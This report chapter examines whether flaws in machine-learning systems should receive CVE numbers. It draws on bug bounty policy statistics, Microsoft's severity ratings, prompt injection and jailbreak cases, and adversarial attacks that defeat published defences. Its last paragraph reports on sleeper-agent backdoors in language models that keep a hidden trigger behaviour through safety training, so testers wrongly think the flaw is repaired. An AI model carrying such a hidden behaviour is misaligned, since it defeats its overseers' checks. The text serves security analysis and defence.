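Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms had CVE numbers. Their example was a warning from the CERT Coordination Center, the security organisation where some of them worked, that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give whatever wrong answers the attacker chooses. The warning had an internal number but no CVE number.

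Under the CVE rules of the time, a flaw had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, should count if it violated the product's security policy, and could count if it did harm. The first rule did not apply to gradient descent, which nobody owns, but the other two arguably did. For example, an attacker might be able to push a product's error rate above the maximum its vendor promised.

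The flaw needed only one CVE number if there was no safe way to use the algorithm. Otherwise, each product that used it unsafely would need its own, which could mean thousands. Programmers know how to handle the errors that computers make in decimal arithmetic, so each product that fails to handle them gets its own number. No safe way of training with gradient descent was known, so a single number would cover every product that used it. One precedent is MD5, an old method of calculating hashes, which has a CVE number because the method itself is weak.

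The comparison with MD5 also shows what would go wrong, because programmers could replace MD5 with a stronger method but had no comparable replacement for gradient descent. A standards body publishes MD5 and can warn people against it, whereas no organisation is responsible for gradient descent. The affected products would include nearly every neural network, but a scanner could not find them because vendors seldom say how they trained a model.

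The severity score would also be of little use, because a flaw in an algorithm would get the same score whether the algorithm ran in a car or in a program that sorts holiday photographs. CVSS scores are based on the worst reasonable case, which for an algorithm might be a car crash. An attacker could act remotely, without access rights or a user's help, and the damage would extend beyond the model to the car. The score would then be the maximum, 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality.

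Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw qualified for a CVE number under a literal reading of the rules. But several analysts at the centre preferred a CWE entry, partly because many organisations must fix every flaw with a CVE number by a deadline, and this one had no fix. The analysts' argument is stronger, because a CVE number is most useful when it leads to a repair. CWE already had an entry for models that mishandle altered inputs, and it now has one for prompt injection, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

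### A CVE number for a trained model

The second thought experiment concerned single models. Xu and colleagues had printed a T-shirt with a pattern that stopped two kinds of image model from detecting the wearer. Developers could download ready-trained versions of both, and Spring and colleagues imagined assigning a CVE number to these files.

A file is easier to identify than an algorithm, but people fine-tune and convert models, and it is unclear which of the resulting models have the same flaw. An engineer can check copied code by looking for the faulty line, but to check a fine-tuned model she would have to print the T-shirt and test the model against it.

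The advice for a model could be more specific than for an algorithm. A company that uses the model to detect intruders could require its staff to wear uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. Neither measure repairs the model, and the company would have to act itself, since the researchers who published the model don't control the company's cameras. Those researchers might also stop sharing models if they thought a CVE number would harm their reputation.

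Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred such entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2019. Their estimate seems far too low if the rules are applied consistently. They also write that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so each model would have at least one open entry, and the Hugging Face Hub now has well over a million models.

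CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID software, may already be a real example. Apple says it fixed the flaw by improving the machine-learning models. It was unusually well placed to do this because it owned the model and the phone, and could send an update to every customer. Apple has not published details, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the repair was.

### What the CVE Program has decided

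In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that the usual process of reporting a flaw, patching it and telling the public would have to change for AI. Repairing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and may not remove the flaw completely. A hospital could therefore have good reason to refuse a patch that stopped a rare attack but made the model miss more tumours, a choice that seldom arises with ordinary software patches.

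*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of security, AI and legal experts. It raises similar doubts about patching and adds that a flaw may disappear by itself when a developer retrains a model regularly. It still recommends that organisations handle AI flaws within their existing security processes and share more information about incidents. Both papers predate most experience with language models, but their doubts about retraining still apply.

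The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE no problem the dangerous blind spot in AI security*. In January, the CVE Program (2025) recorded that members gave "surprisingly mixed" answers when the group asked which cases should get a CVE number. By October, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group thinks most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook.

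Zafran describes an early conclusion that a prompt injection should generally not get a CVE number if it only evades a filter, but can get one if, for example, it exposes personal data. CVE-2024-3303 fits this approach. It is a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion. The entry lists the affected versions, and the number applies to GitLab's product regardless of which language model it used.

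NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position. It argues that a model under attack usually computes exactly what its weights specify, and that the fault lies with an application that lets strangers query the model freely or shows them too much information. A CVE number for one model would add nothing if every model has the same weakness. The exception is a deliberately backdoored weights file, which users can identify and delete.

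NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them from being assigned CVE numbers. It compares the model to the database in an SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the application around it is at fault. But language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, so the application's developer may not be able to fully repair the flaw, even if it is assigned to the application.

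Since then, much of the CVE Program's public work on AI has instead dealt with the large number of ordinary software flaws that people find with AI tools. More than 700 people registered for a forum on this problem in July 2026, where participants reported duplicates, false alarms and overworked maintainers (CVE Program, 2026). A large number of entries for models that nobody can patch would add to this load.

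### Which flaws AI companies accept

Companies decide for themselves which reports they want. Many publish a disclosure policy, and some run a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 AI companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

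These policies mentioned types of AI flaw 140 times, 94 times as eligible and 46 times as excluded. The table shows some of these types.

| Type of flaw | Eligible | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

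Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that expose data or let someone act without permission. They also welcome reports of model extraction, probably because they could lose their own intellectual property. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies excluded problems with no demonstrable effect on security, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI excluded problems that it could not fix directly.

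In these policies, "expected" behaviour includes errors that a company anticipates but does not intend, such as a model occasionally inventing facts. This report still counts such errors as unexpected behaviour. The exclusion is practical because a company could not afford to pay for every wrong answer. It is less convincing for a repeatable failure, such as the overlooked nodules, because the vendor could investigate and perhaps repair it.

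A company may also fix flaws that its policy doesn't cover. The policy for the programming tool Cursor didn't include AI flaws, but its developers patched one that let a prompt injection run code. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, without requiring the finder to show that anyone's data leaked. The distinction between security flaws and bad output is therefore partly a business decision.

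### Microsoft's severity ratings

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) gave Microsoft's engineers a list of threats to AI systems without severity ratings. Microsoft later added ratings and announced an update in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current guide rates a flaw by what an attacker can do with it in a particular service, so engineers don't have to imagine every possible use of an algorithm.

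Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or act with that user's rights, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. The Copilot leak appears to qualify as Critical. The same ratings apply to adversarial examples, but an altered scan that only makes a model overlook a tumour doesn't meet the conditions for Critical or Important, although it could do more harm than a stolen email.

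The rating for a leak through a model's answers depends on how confidential the leaked information is. Copying a model is Critical if its weights are confidential and Low if they are public. Reconstructing confidential training data is Important, and establishing that a record was in the training set is Moderate. Extracting a system prompt does not count as a vulnerability.

Microsoft gives harmful or biased text no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate it. Many of the companies in Piao and colleagues' sample don't promise even that. The guide's position on model extraction matches that of most of those companies, but it conflicts with NVIDIA's view that extraction exploits normal behaviour. The conflict is smaller in practice because Microsoft rates flaws in its own services and can restrict what they reveal.

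### Repairs compared

| Trouble | Who usually finds it | Repair | Can anyone verify the repair? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | Security researchers | Patch | Usually, by reading the new code and repeating the attack | Computers that nobody has updated |
| Unexpected behaviour caused by code | Users, or testers who compare two versions | Patch | Usually, against a correct calculation | Old results, and models trained with the faulty code |
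| Unexpected behaviour learned from data | Users at a new site | Better data and retraining | Only by sampling | Other misleading correlations |
| Corner case | Users, testers or attackers | More examples and retraining, or referral to a person | For the known case | Other rare inputs |
| Prompt injection | Security researchers | Filters and limits on the model's access | Access limits yes, filters only by sampling | A model that attackers can still fool |
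| IP leakage through answers | The provider, from account records | Limits on queries and less detailed answers | Only against known methods | Everything already copied |
| Theft of a weights file | The provider, or nobody | Patch and access limits | For the route the thief used | The stolen copy |

Verification differs most between code and models. When OpenCV's developers added limits on image size, anyone could read the new condition and see that it rejected every oversized image, including ones nobody had tried. An engineer who retrains a model can only test examples. If it passes n tests, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level follows from

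(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 successful tests, the model may still fail on up to about 0.3% of similar inputs. This limit assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, and an attacker will look for inputs that don't.

### Repairs that failed

Software patches also fail, as happened with llama.cpp's incomplete buffer check and Anthropic's removal of its workaround. In both cases, engineers could find and correct the remaining mistake in the code.

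Repairs to models have been less successful. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of training a network to sort small photographs into ten classes: ordinary training, adversarial training with gradient-sign images, and adversarial training with images from the more thorough PGD attack. The table gives the share of correct answers.

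| Training | Unaltered images | Gradient-sign attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| With gradient-sign images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| With PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

An engineer who tested the second network only with the attack used in its training would have thought the flaw was repaired, but PGD fooled the network every time. The third network did better, although PGD still fooled it on more than half of the images. It also got 12.7% of the unaltered images wrong, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. Lohn and Hoffman later warned about this loss of accuracy, which would affect patients whose scans nobody had attacked.

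The network is old, but later defences had similar trouble. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, showed how to get around 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. Most of the developers had already tried to test their defences against an attacker who knew how the defences worked.

Retraining can also hide a flaw. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, gave language models a backdoor that made them write a hateful sentence when a trigger appeared. They then searched for other prompts that produced the sentence and trained the models not to write it. The models almost stopped writing it on those prompts but still did so nearly every time the real trigger appeared, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have reported a successful repair.
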